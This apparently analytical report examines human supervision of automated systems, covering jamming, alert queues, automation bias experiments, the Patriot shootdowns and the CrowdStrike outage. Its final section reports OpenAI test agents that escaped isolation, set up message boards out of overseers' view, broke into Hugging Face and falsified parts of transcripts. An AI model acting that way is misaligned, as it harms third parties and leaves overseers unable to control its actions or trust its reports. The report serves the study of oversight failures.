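Jamming is safer still if it stops automatically unless someone renews the permission. Suppose a jammer may transmit for 30 seconds after each message from the supervisor's console, which sends one every five seconds. If the link fails completely, the jamming ends within 30 seconds. But if enemy interference lets only one message in five through, the chance that six in a row fail is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so the jammer would keep stopping when the brigade still needed it. If the permission lasted two minutes, 24 messages in a row would have to fail, and the chance of that is about 0.5%, but a faulty jammer could then run for two minutes after losing contact.

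These messages show that the link works but not that anyone is watching, because a console can keep sending them while the supervisor is asleep.

A jammer that loses its link to the supervisor should stop in some cases and continue in others. If a missile is seconds away from an aircraft, the self-protection jammer should keep jamming, since stopping could kill the crew and the engagement will soon be over. A drone jamming satellite navigation near an airport should stop. In cases between these, the system could limit itself to a short list of frequencies known to be free of friendly and civilian users. The supervisor can't intervene while the link is down, so someone has to choose the response for each type of jamming before the mission.

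### The opponent's screen

The supervisor of an electronic warfare system can't directly observe whether jamming has worked, because the effect takes place in the opponent's receiver, which gives off almost nothing that a sensor could measure. A cyber defender, by contrast, can check whether an isolated computer has stopped sending files. When the supervisor jams a radio network, she can still hear the enemy's transmitters, but she doesn't know what the people receiving those transmissions can hear. She can learn slightly more when she jams a radar, because it usually transmits and receives in the same place and may change frequency or raise its power in response, but she still can't see what its operator sees on the screen.

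Suppose the brigade's receivers stop detecting a missile battery's tracking radar ten seconds after the jamming starts. The battery's crew may have lost the aircraft, or they may have passed the target to another radar, switched to a camera, or changed to a mode the receivers don't recognise. They may also have turned the radar off for fear of a missile that homes on it.

To see how little the silence proves, suppose that this kind of jamming works half the time. When it works, the radar goes silent in 80% of cases. When it fails, the radar goes silent in 40% of cases, for one of the other reasons. The probability that the jamming worked, given that the radar went silent, is

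**(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%**

The silence raises the supervisor's confidence that the jamming worked from 50% to only 67%. If the crew went silent equally often whether or not the jamming worked, her confidence would stay at 50%.

This problem has arisen in the war in Ukraine, where both armies now use some drones that trail an optical fibre and need no radio link. A unit that jams the control signals of radio drones may see those signals disappear and conclude that it has defeated the drone threat, when the enemy has only switched to fibre-optic drones.

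Poor feedback also affects a cognitive system's future actions. If the system treats a silent radar as a success, an opponent can train it to choose badly. During the first week, the opponent's radar crews could switch off whenever they met one particular deception, and the supervisor would see excellent results. Once the system had come to prefer that deception, the crews could ignore it on the day of the main attack.

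Better evidence of whether the jamming worked has to come from outside the jammer. An observer might see a drone fall, or an intercepted message might include a complaint about lost contact. The U.S. Army has its intelligence staff assess how friendly electronic warfare affects the enemy. Their assessment may take hours, and until it arrives, the word "effective" on the supervisor's screen is only an estimate by the software. That is too late for the jammer's next transmission, but staff can still use the assessment to correct the library before the next day's mission.

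### Getting permission to transmit

Some of the limits come from outside the brigade. Two users of one frequency can disrupt each other, so the Pentagon must coordinate its spectrum use with other agencies and private companies, as GAO's *DOD and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration Should Improve External Collaboration* (2026) explains. The bands are also valuable to both the Pentagon and these other users. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO greenlights 5 large-scale spectrum sharing tech demonstrations* (October 2025) reported five contracts for large trials of sharing technology, while the Pentagon was arguing that it needed continued access for its planned Golden Dome missile defence.

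According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Project Spectrum Strike*, getting permission in the United States is a manual, sequential, paper-based process that can take 75 to 180 days. In June 2026 the unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, offered $2 million in prizes for software that would cut approvals to less than five days. The communications and aviation regulators are partners in the project. The final demonstrations, using simulated data for an armoured brigade, were scheduled for August at Fort Carson.

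DIU asked for a design in which AI agents read the application forms, check them against the regulators' rules and model how far the signals would travel. The software handles routine requests and flags those with a high risk of interference for a person to review. DIU wants to avoid "persistent human-in-the-loop bottlenecking" while providing "human-on-the-loop functionality". A person can easily read a form in five days, so the argument for taking people out of the loop depends on the number of forms and the state of the databases. Connecting the databases and ending duplicate data entry could provide much of the time saving, even if a person still approved every request.

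DIU also requires a false negative rate of 0% for critical interference with flight safety or satellite navigation, meaning that the software must never pass a request that would cause such interference. This is the right goal, but testing can't prove that software has met it. Software that missed 1% of dangerous requests would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 test cases without a miss, so the supervisor needs results from a long run of difficult test cases. The supervisor also needs to know how often the software flags requests needlessly, because it could reach 0% by flagging every request.

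DIU scores the software partly on how well it predicts whether regulators will approve a request. This is easy to test against old decisions, but it rewards software for repeating the regulators' past mistakes. Measuring the interference that approved transmissions cause would take longer but be more useful.

The project would also build a library of approved activities, which units could request with one click. As with response rules in cyber defence, one approval covers every later use. A jamming exercise that was harmless when approved may no longer be harmless if a hospital has since opened a helicopter pad nearby, so each entry should have an expiry date and a defined area.

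Drones are increasing the pressure to approve spectrum use faster. On 28 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, signed a memo on defences against them. ExecutiveGov reports that it directs the Pentagon's chief information officer to support Spectrum Strike and recommend quicker spectrum approvals for counter-drone equipment. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and any refusal must come with a signed explanation. Counting delay as a risk is sensible, because a base waiting for a frequency can't jam the drone overhead. But requiring an explanation for every refusal will probably discourage refusals, including some that would have been right.

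Planning software can find some conflicts before anyone transmits. In April 2025, the US military launched a tool that lets commanders compare plans for using the spectrum and test them in a virtual environment, according to DISA (2025). A simulation can miss conflicts with emitters that aren't on its list, such as new civilian radios that the brigade doesn't know about.

### Can jamming do lasting harm?

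ADBR suggests that people may object less to a machine controlling jamming than to one controlling a weapon that destroys its target. American policy on autonomous weapons similarly exempts some non-lethal attacks on equipment from review by senior officials. The argument is strong for an aircraft's self-protection jammer. A jammer that mistakes a friendly radar for a hostile one may spoil part of a radar picture for a few seconds, whereas an automatic missile that made the same mistake could kill the radar's crew.

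The argument is weak because jamming can do permanent harm, which is *K* in the earlier formula for the harm from a mistaken action, *F* = *h* × (*R* + *U*) + *K*. Jamming can look harmless because the signal returns as soon as the jammer stops, so the time needed to undo it, *U*, is close to zero. Stopping the jammer does not reduce *K*, which depends entirely on what people were using the signal for.

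An airliner that loses satellite navigation at cruising height, as many have near recent wars, usually has other ways to navigate and time to use them. A rescue helicopter descending towards a hospital in fog may have no alternative and no time. Ambulance crews get their calls by radio, and losing it for two minutes can be too long for a patient whose heart has stopped. A drone that loses its control signal may hover, land, fly home or fall, depending on its programming. If it is carrying explosives over a town, where it hits may depend on when the jamming starts.

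Strong transmissions can also cause physical harm close to the jammer. The U.S. Army manual lists three dangers: people can absorb harmful amounts of energy, sparks can ignite fuel, and the energy can set off the electrical devices that detonate explosives or launch ejection seats. A system that raises its own power whenever the enemy's signal gets stronger therefore needs a power limit that is lower near a refuelling point or an ammunition store. The manual also classes electronic attack as a form of "fires", the category that includes artillery.

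A commander could reasonably let software jam by itself where nobody else depends on the band, and require approval before it jams satellite navigation or emergency frequencies near a town. Drones make this rule hard to keep. An attacking drone may be using satellite navigation over the town, and at 30 metres a second it covers the last 1,800 metres in a minute, less time than the supervisor in the earlier example needed to intervene.

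## How much can one person supervise, and which errors are missed?

One person can supervise less than her average workload suggests, because alerts arrive in clusters and each one delays those behind it. A very light workload is also a problem, because people who watch for rare events soon start to miss them. She is most likely to miss errors that produce no alert and errors that closely resemble a real threat.

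### Alerts in a queue

The share of a supervisor's time that alerts take up is her utilisation:

**utilisation = arrival rate × handling time**

If an analyst gets 30 alerts an hour and spends 90 seconds on each, she is busy for 45 minutes in every hour, a utilisation of 75%. That seems to leave plenty of slack. But the alerts don't come neatly every two minutes. Sometimes four come at once, and the last has to wait while she deals with the other three. In the simplest model of a queue with one person serving it,

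**mean time to clear an alert = handling time ÷ (1 − utilisation)**

At 75% utilisation, the mean time per alert is 90 ÷ 0.25 = 360 seconds, or six minutes, most of it waiting. With 36 alerts an hour, utilisation rises to 90% and the mean time to 15 minutes, so a fifth more alerts makes the mean time two and a half times as long. At 40 an hour she is busy all the time and the backlog keeps growing.

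| Alerts an hour | Utilisation | Mean time to clear | Cleared within 60 seconds | Still open after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 2 minutes | 39% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 50% | 3 minutes | 28% | 0.7% |
| 30 | 75% | 6 minutes | 15% | 8% |
| 36 | 90% | 15 minutes | 6% | 37% |
| 38 | 95% | 30 minutes | 3% | 61% |

The 60-second column applies to isolation software that waits a minute before disconnecting a computer, so that an analyst can veto it. An analyst with 30 alerts an hour can decide in time on only 15% of them. The other isolations go ahead, even if she would have vetoed them. A five-minute window would raise the share to 57%, but it would also leave every real intruder connected for five minutes.

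The model assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times vary widely, and that the analyst takes alerts in order and never takes a break. Real attacks violate the first assumption because one intruder can set off dozens of alerts. Sixty alerts that arrive together take the analyst 90 minutes to clear, even if the rest of the day is quiet. Software that merges duplicates and puts urgent alerts first helps a great deal, but the least urgent alerts then wait even longer.

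Analysts can also shorten the queue by checking each alert less thoroughly. If the analyst with 36 alerts an hour spends 60 seconds on each instead of 90, the mean time to clear an alert falls from 15 minutes to two and a half. A manager who looks only at clearing times will see an improvement, and may not find out that she saved the time by no longer checking who was logged in.

### How many drones can one person run?

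For drones and other robots, researchers use a similar calculation called fan-out, the number of machines that one operator can keep working:

**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it performing acceptably again. If each drone can search by itself for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can run ten, because the other nine can keep searching while she deals with one.

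This assumes that she turns to each drone at the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, corrected the formula by adding the time that drones spend waiting:

**fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

A drone may wait in a queue while the operator handles another one, or it may wait because she hasn't noticed that it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell call the second kind a wait caused by loss of situation awareness. If each kind adds half a minute, the fan-out in the example drops from ten to 5.5, so she can run five drones.

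In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, including the time drones spend waiting for the operator cut the predicted number one person could control by up to 67%. Loss of situation awareness caused most of the delay. Highly automated management by exception should remove most of the queue by reducing how often drones need help, but the operator still has to notice when they do, and the prediction still fell by 36%.

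The corrected numbers may still be too high. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, argues that older fan-out models are too optimistic, partly because neglect time does not separate what the robot can do from how the operator behaves. An operator may leave a drone alone for nine minutes because it is doing well or because she is busy with something else.

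Fan-out is also a flawed guide to supervision because it counts the machines an operator can keep productive. A drone that follows the wrong truck for an hour without slowing down or requesting help needs no attention by this measure. The number of drones whose mistakes the operator would catch is probably much smaller than the number she can keep productive.

### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing echoes. In the experiment he published in 1948, servicemen spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps. They had to press a key whenever it took a double step, which happened about 24 times an hour. They missed roughly 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. This fall in detection of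 rare events as a watch goes on is called the vigilance decrement.

The task was dull but simple, and it gave the men far more to detect than the supervisor of a good automated system would have. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air-defence centre after the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq, described a missile crew's job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

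Supervisors may also be slow to take over when an automated system fails. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had volunteers make navigation decisions for a car journey. Some worked unaided, some got advice from an expert system, and some let the system decide. When the system failed, people who had been using full automation took longer to make decisions than those who had worked unaided. They had taken in the facts about as well as the others, but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the change from actively solving a problem to passively watching the system solve it. Their volunteers weren't military operators, and choosing a route is much easier than identifying an aircraft, but there is little reason to think that a harder task would make it easier to take over.

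Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) tested whether asking for the operator's consent keeps her more involved. Twelve participants controlled one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. They did so by hand, under management by consent and under management by exception. The software's suggestions were always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for others, and no participant knew beforehand which they had. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives.

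This is evidence against putting people on the loop when they have time to be in it. But twelve people is a small sample, and nobody handled more than four drones. An operator with four drones can read each proposal, which is impossible for an analyst whose software proposes two isolations a second. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, also recommend designing for consent to protect against automation bias, except where there is almost no time to respond. They ran no experiment to test this recommendation.

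### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice from a machine (errors of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alert (errors of omission). We know more from experiments about errors of commission, but errors of omission are probably the greater danger for a supervisor on the loop, because nothing prompts the supervisor to look.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on a national security task. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually got a recommendation from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with very little background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more were the most prone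 to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most background. That last group was small, since only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered both questions about how AI works.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the comparison group. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

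The cadets' training may explain the difference between the groups, as Kahn and colleagues cautiously suggest, but the cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds without advice, they identified 77% of the aircraft and the public identified 52%, while guessing between the two possible answers would average 50%. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have no good reason to overrule an adviser. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, though five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers.

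Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that distrust of algorithms was much more common than automation bias. This rejection rate is doubtful because the analysis seems to include more trials than they describe. They say it covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the 702 members of the public saw five easier pictures each and got AI advice on about 45% of all their pictures, which makes roughly 1,580 trials with advice, and the analysis has 1,592. The cadets' numbers match in the same way. If the analysis did include every trial with AI advice, it would count people as rejecting correct advice when they were right from the start, heard the AI agree and kept their answer.

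The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they believed the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of the time) as when they believed testing was still under way (4.6%). The public made hardly any distinction. The advice was right or wrong at random under either description, so although it is sensible to pay attention to testing, the cadets were trusting a label unrelated to the advice's accuracy. An analyst who relies on the word "accredited" beside a detection model could make the same mistake.

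The survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for vigilance to fade. Every participant answered before seeing the machine's answer, whereas a person on the loop usually sees the machine's conclusion first. The design could not measure errors of omission.

Accurate software can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. More accurate software can still be the better choice for commanders. Suppose one system makes ten errors per hundred cases and its supervisor catches six, so four get through. Another makes one error per hundred cases and its supervisor catches only a fifth of such errors, so an average of 0.8 get through. The second system is safer, but its supervisor contributes very little to that safety, so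 it would be a mistake to rely on her as the main safeguard.

### What is known about security analysts

Research on analysts who work with AI is recent and mostly describes how they use it. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in a working security operations centre put to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to interpret technical data, such as an unfamiliar command, or to improve the wording of a report, and they made the important judgements themselves. They were using the model as a reference tool, which differs from supervising an agent that isolates computers, because the agent acts without being asked.

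Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, divided the work of a security operations centre into 29 functions and judged how much attention each needs. Most of the valuable functions need a lot, and only a few, such as routine data collection, need none. They also proposed a thirtieth function, supervising the AI agents, which suggests that agents add work as well as remove it. The framework rests on the judgement of its designers and other experts, not on measurements of analysts at work. Neither study shows how many of an agent's mistaken isolations an analyst would catch.

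### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented failures of on-the-loop supervision are the two Patriot shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Because Patriot is a weapon, its mistakes are deadlier than wrongly isolating a computer or misaiming a camera, but its crews, like the supervisors of cyber defence and surveillance systems, had to monitor software that acts by itself.

Much of the public account comes from John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led a study of its operators after the shootdowns. In 1992 he had warned the Army about its use of automation, so he has a stake in showing that the warning was right. His main conclusions agree with those of a Defense Science Board task force (2005), though the Pentagon has published only a summary of its report.

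The Patriot missile system can run with an operator in the loop (semi-automatic mode) or on the loop (automatic mode). According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no airliners. The Army at first told units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too quickly for semi-automatic mode, and the apparent success persuaded the Army to rely on it. Afterwards the Army put less experienced people in the crews and trained them less.

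In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, at least eight of them successfully. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for each missile. The Defense Science Board pointed out that some 60 batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a minute error rate could kill someone. Finding fifty launchers in a province's traffic is difficult for the same reason. Two of the 11 American engagements hit friendly aircraft. That is 18% of engagements but only about one in 20,000 sorties, and peacetime tests would be unlikely to reveal an error that rare.

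On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query to identify it and got no answer. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men on board.

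Several things had gone wrong beforehand. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq might have, and a descending aircraft could meet those criteria. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit didn't show. A second, unencrypted identification code could have helped, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see wider air traffic.

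Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British inquiry gives about a minute, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, and Cummings and colleagues give about fifteen seconds. They may be counting from different moments. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the Tornado had been a missile.

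After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. In Hawley's account, radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the crews to prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the predicted intercept point, it turned on its own seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18.

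So a safeguard that commanders had added to give people more control failed because one of them didn't know, or had forgotten, what the software would do when he released it. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, arguing that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and that the board was judging with hindsight. He is persuasive about the crews. The tactical director's case is harder, since an officer is expected to know what his orders will do, but a switch that turned an order to get ready into an order to fire made that much more difficult.

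### Explanations, training, staff and rotation

A common proposal is to have the machine explain its decisions. An explanation drawn from the same data as the decision can expose faulty reasoning, but it can't reveal that the data are incomplete. For the Tornado, an accurate explanation might have read "descending towards this battery, matches missile profile, no reply to identification query", which would have made the Patriot crew more confident. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti in which the most effective designs got people to check the answer independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

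Investigators recommend more training more often than any other remedy, but the Patriot case shows why the content of training matters more than the amount. The British inquiry found that the crew were fully trained. Their training had covered generic threats but not false alarms, and had taught them to trust the computer. Hawley reports that the Army has since added cases like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. But he wrote in 2017 that courses were still too short and that crews still made similar errors in tests when events departed from the script.

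Extra staff can greatly shorten a queue. If a second analyst is added and the two share 36 alerts an hour, each is busy 45% of the time, and the mean time to clear an alert falls from 15 minutes to just under two. A budget officer may well remove one of them because both are idle for more than half of their shift. In simulations of several operators sharing a group of robots, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence that people may do better when they work below full capacity.

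If the second analyst instead repeats the first one's checks, the queue gets no shorter, and the benefit depends on whether they make different mistakes. Two analysts who each miss a fifth of errors would together miss 4% if their mistakes were independent, but they might still miss a fifth if both are looking at the same wrong symbol on the same display. After 2003 the Army decided that two people in a van were too few to control a Patriot battery's fire and tried a larger coordination centre. Hawley reported that friendly-fire incidents were still far too frequent in a 2006 test, but he also judged the test unit poorly trained, so the test is weak evidence about whether the larger team helped.

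There is good experimental evidence for rotating people whose only task is to watch. When Mackworth's servicemen alternated half an hour at the dial with half an hour of rest, their performance didn't decline. But they didn't need to know what had happened on the dial before their turn. A cyber analyst taking over from a colleague has to learn which alerts are open, what the colleague suspected and which servers are down for maintenance. Half-hour turns would mean 15 handovers in an eight-hour shift, and at five minutes each, these would take 75 minutes of overlap. Longer turns with varied work in between may suit her better, and she should avoid handing over during an attack if possible.

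### Losing the skill to intervene

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that found some of the skills Patriot officers need to keep track of the air situation "have atrophied". The Army had trained them mainly to deal with ballistic missiles for 12 years, so they had little practice in following friendly and enemy aircraft, the skill they would have needed to doubt the computer in March 2003.

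Automation was only partly to blame for this. The Army chose what to train for, and Hawley adds that its personnel system moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Some of them had never acquired the skills in the first place. Aviation offers a clearer case of skill fading from disuse. Hawley notes that pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight controls have lost basic flying proficiency.

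The same could happen in cyber defence. If software closed 95% of alerts by itself, an analyst who used to investigate 200 a week would get ten, and would need 20 weeks to get as much practice as she used to get in one. Those ten would be harder, and each might teach her more. But a recruit who joined later would never see the easy cases that taught the analyst what normal traffic looks like. The recruit would need that knowledge to recognise when the software had isolated a healthy computer.

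Simulators can replace some of the lost practice. According to Hawley, their main limitation is that extreme situations, where a skilled operator matters most, are the hardest to train for. An instructor can easily recreate the Tornado's descent, but few would have thought to include an order to get ready that makes a launcher fire.

### Time and independent information

People catch a machine's mistakes when they can check its output against evidence it hasn't already interpreted for them. The West Point cadets had the picture of the aircraft in front of them and made up their own minds before the AI's advice arrived, and they rejected wrong advice more than nine times out of ten. Their task was simple and the evidence was clear, so a supervisor in combat will probably do worse.

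The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had nothing comparable, because everything they knew about the aircraft came through the system that had misclassified it. The Ministry of Defence inquiry considered that a better view of the wider air picture would probably have led them to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken identification system. This is hypothetical but plausible, because the coalition knew where its aircraft were supposed to be and the battery lacked the equipment to get that information.

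Some organisations keep people alert around dangerous technology for years. Hawley's examples are air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, where staff expect things to go wrong and look for small signs of trouble. He did not think the Patriot units met this standard, even in 2017. Meeting it takes stable crews and long practice, and he warns that such organisations are often at odds with the larger institutions they belong to.

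More human control isn't always safer. Hawley accepts that defending against a large salvo of ballistic missiles requires a high degree of automation, and that operators who intervene too much would be overwhelmed. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control for Patriot, but acknowledged that heavy missile attacks call for a largely automatic system. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot launched again during the invasion. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the troops the batteries defended lost much of their protection. The arrangement worked partly because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

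## What has happened when supervision was thin?

In most documented failures of supervision, somebody was on duty and some kind of alarm had gone off, but supervision still failed for different reasons. CrowdStrike's staff could no longer reach the computers their software had crashed, and OpenAI's incident responders didn't know what their colleagues had seen weeks earlier. Armed forces have published little about such failures apart from the Patriot shootdowns, so companies, which have had to explain themselves to customers and regulators, provide much of the best evidence.

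### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a customer's computer for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Windows sensors a new file of detection settings to collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The sensors loaded the file automatically. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file made the sensors check a twenty-first value in a list of only twenty, and Windows crashed when they read past the end of the list.

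CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) dates the faulty file 04:09 UTC and the corrected file 05:27 UTC, and Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* gives the same times for the start and end of the faulty release. CrowdStrike therefore withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows, though many of the affected computers ran critical services.

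That averages 109,000 computers a minute, but the crashes probably didn't come at a steady rate, because a computer that is switched on and connected can load a new file almost at once. If most of the crashes came in the first 15 minutes, withdrawing the file after 39 minutes instead of 78 would have saved few computers. The two times also don't show how long the staff took to notice the problem and how long to decide what to do.

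Withdrawing the file protected every computer that hadn't yet loaded it, but computers that crashed each time they started couldn't stay online long enough to fetch the correction. Technicians had to repair many of these by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July, nearly six days after the release, and about 99% by 29 July. Both figures include sensors on computers that never crashed. If a third of the computers had crashed, about one in eleven of those would still have been offline when 97% of all sensors were online.

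CrowdStrike couldn't undo what its software had done, and its customers had no authority over when they received files of this kind. An administrator could choose to run an older version of the sensor, but that setting didn't delay these files, so a hospital couldn't wait a day to see whether the file crashed anyone else's computers. CrowdStrike has since given customers more control and begun to release such files in stages.

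The fault was an ordinary programming error, not a misjudgment by an AI. It still matters to military cyber defenders because their software can also act on thousands of friendly computers at once. Suppose isolation software cut off 10,000 laptops and also closed the connection that carries the order to reconnect them. A supervisor might notice within a minute, but if each laptop then needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, fifty technicians would take 50 hours to reconnect them all.

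### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents on computers it thought were isolated, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Some of the agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for something that would help them pass the test. The incident involved agents under test rather than a defence system.

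The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for each other and reached the internet without permission | One team noticed |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal software server | Investigated an alert, traced it to the test and let the test continue |
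| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took the server offline and removed the agents' access |
| 7–8 July | Found a new way onto the internet and started a new message board | Restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Took no action, because they didn't know |
| 16–17 July | Continued to probe OpenAI's own network | Read Hugging Face's announcement of the attack and asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
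| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated a new alert, stopped the tests and connected the agents to the attack |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack. Responders traced it to the test and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Because the test itself involved hacking, an alert about hacking was probably easy to dismiss.

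On 5 July the staff went much further and took the server offline, which stopped the agents for about three days. Then the tests resumed, and within roughly a day the agents had found another flaw. The staff had fixed the flaw they knew about but had not dealt with agents looking for ways to cooperate when they were supposed to work separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. A team had seen both in late May, and responders had found the board again in June.

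The staff had weeks to act and had shown that they could switch the server off, but no one person had all the information. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, visited OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. A person spending ten seconds on each message or file would need about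 194 hours to read them all, but a single message would have been enough to show that agents meant to be isolated were communicating with one another.

Some of the agents also recognised the problem in their written reasoning. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," and then carried on. After the incident, OpenAI ran the automatic review software from its products on some of the records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is promising, but OpenAI knew what was in the records when it chose them. In live use, the software would also have to distinguish an attack on a real company from thousands of simulated attacks that the agents were supposed to carry out.

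Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but they couldn't establish why so many ended then. Their investigation didn't cover OpenAI's response, so the public account of who knew what and when comes mainly from OpenAI. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, which shows why an agent shouldn't be able to rewrite its own logs.

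Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers moved through the company's systems over a weekend before software that uses a language model to sort alerts flagged them. The company has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this one didn't. When staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the staff had to switch to a model they could run themselves. A military team that plans to investigate an attack with a hosted model should find out beforehand whether safety filters will block the evidence.

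California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that that figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

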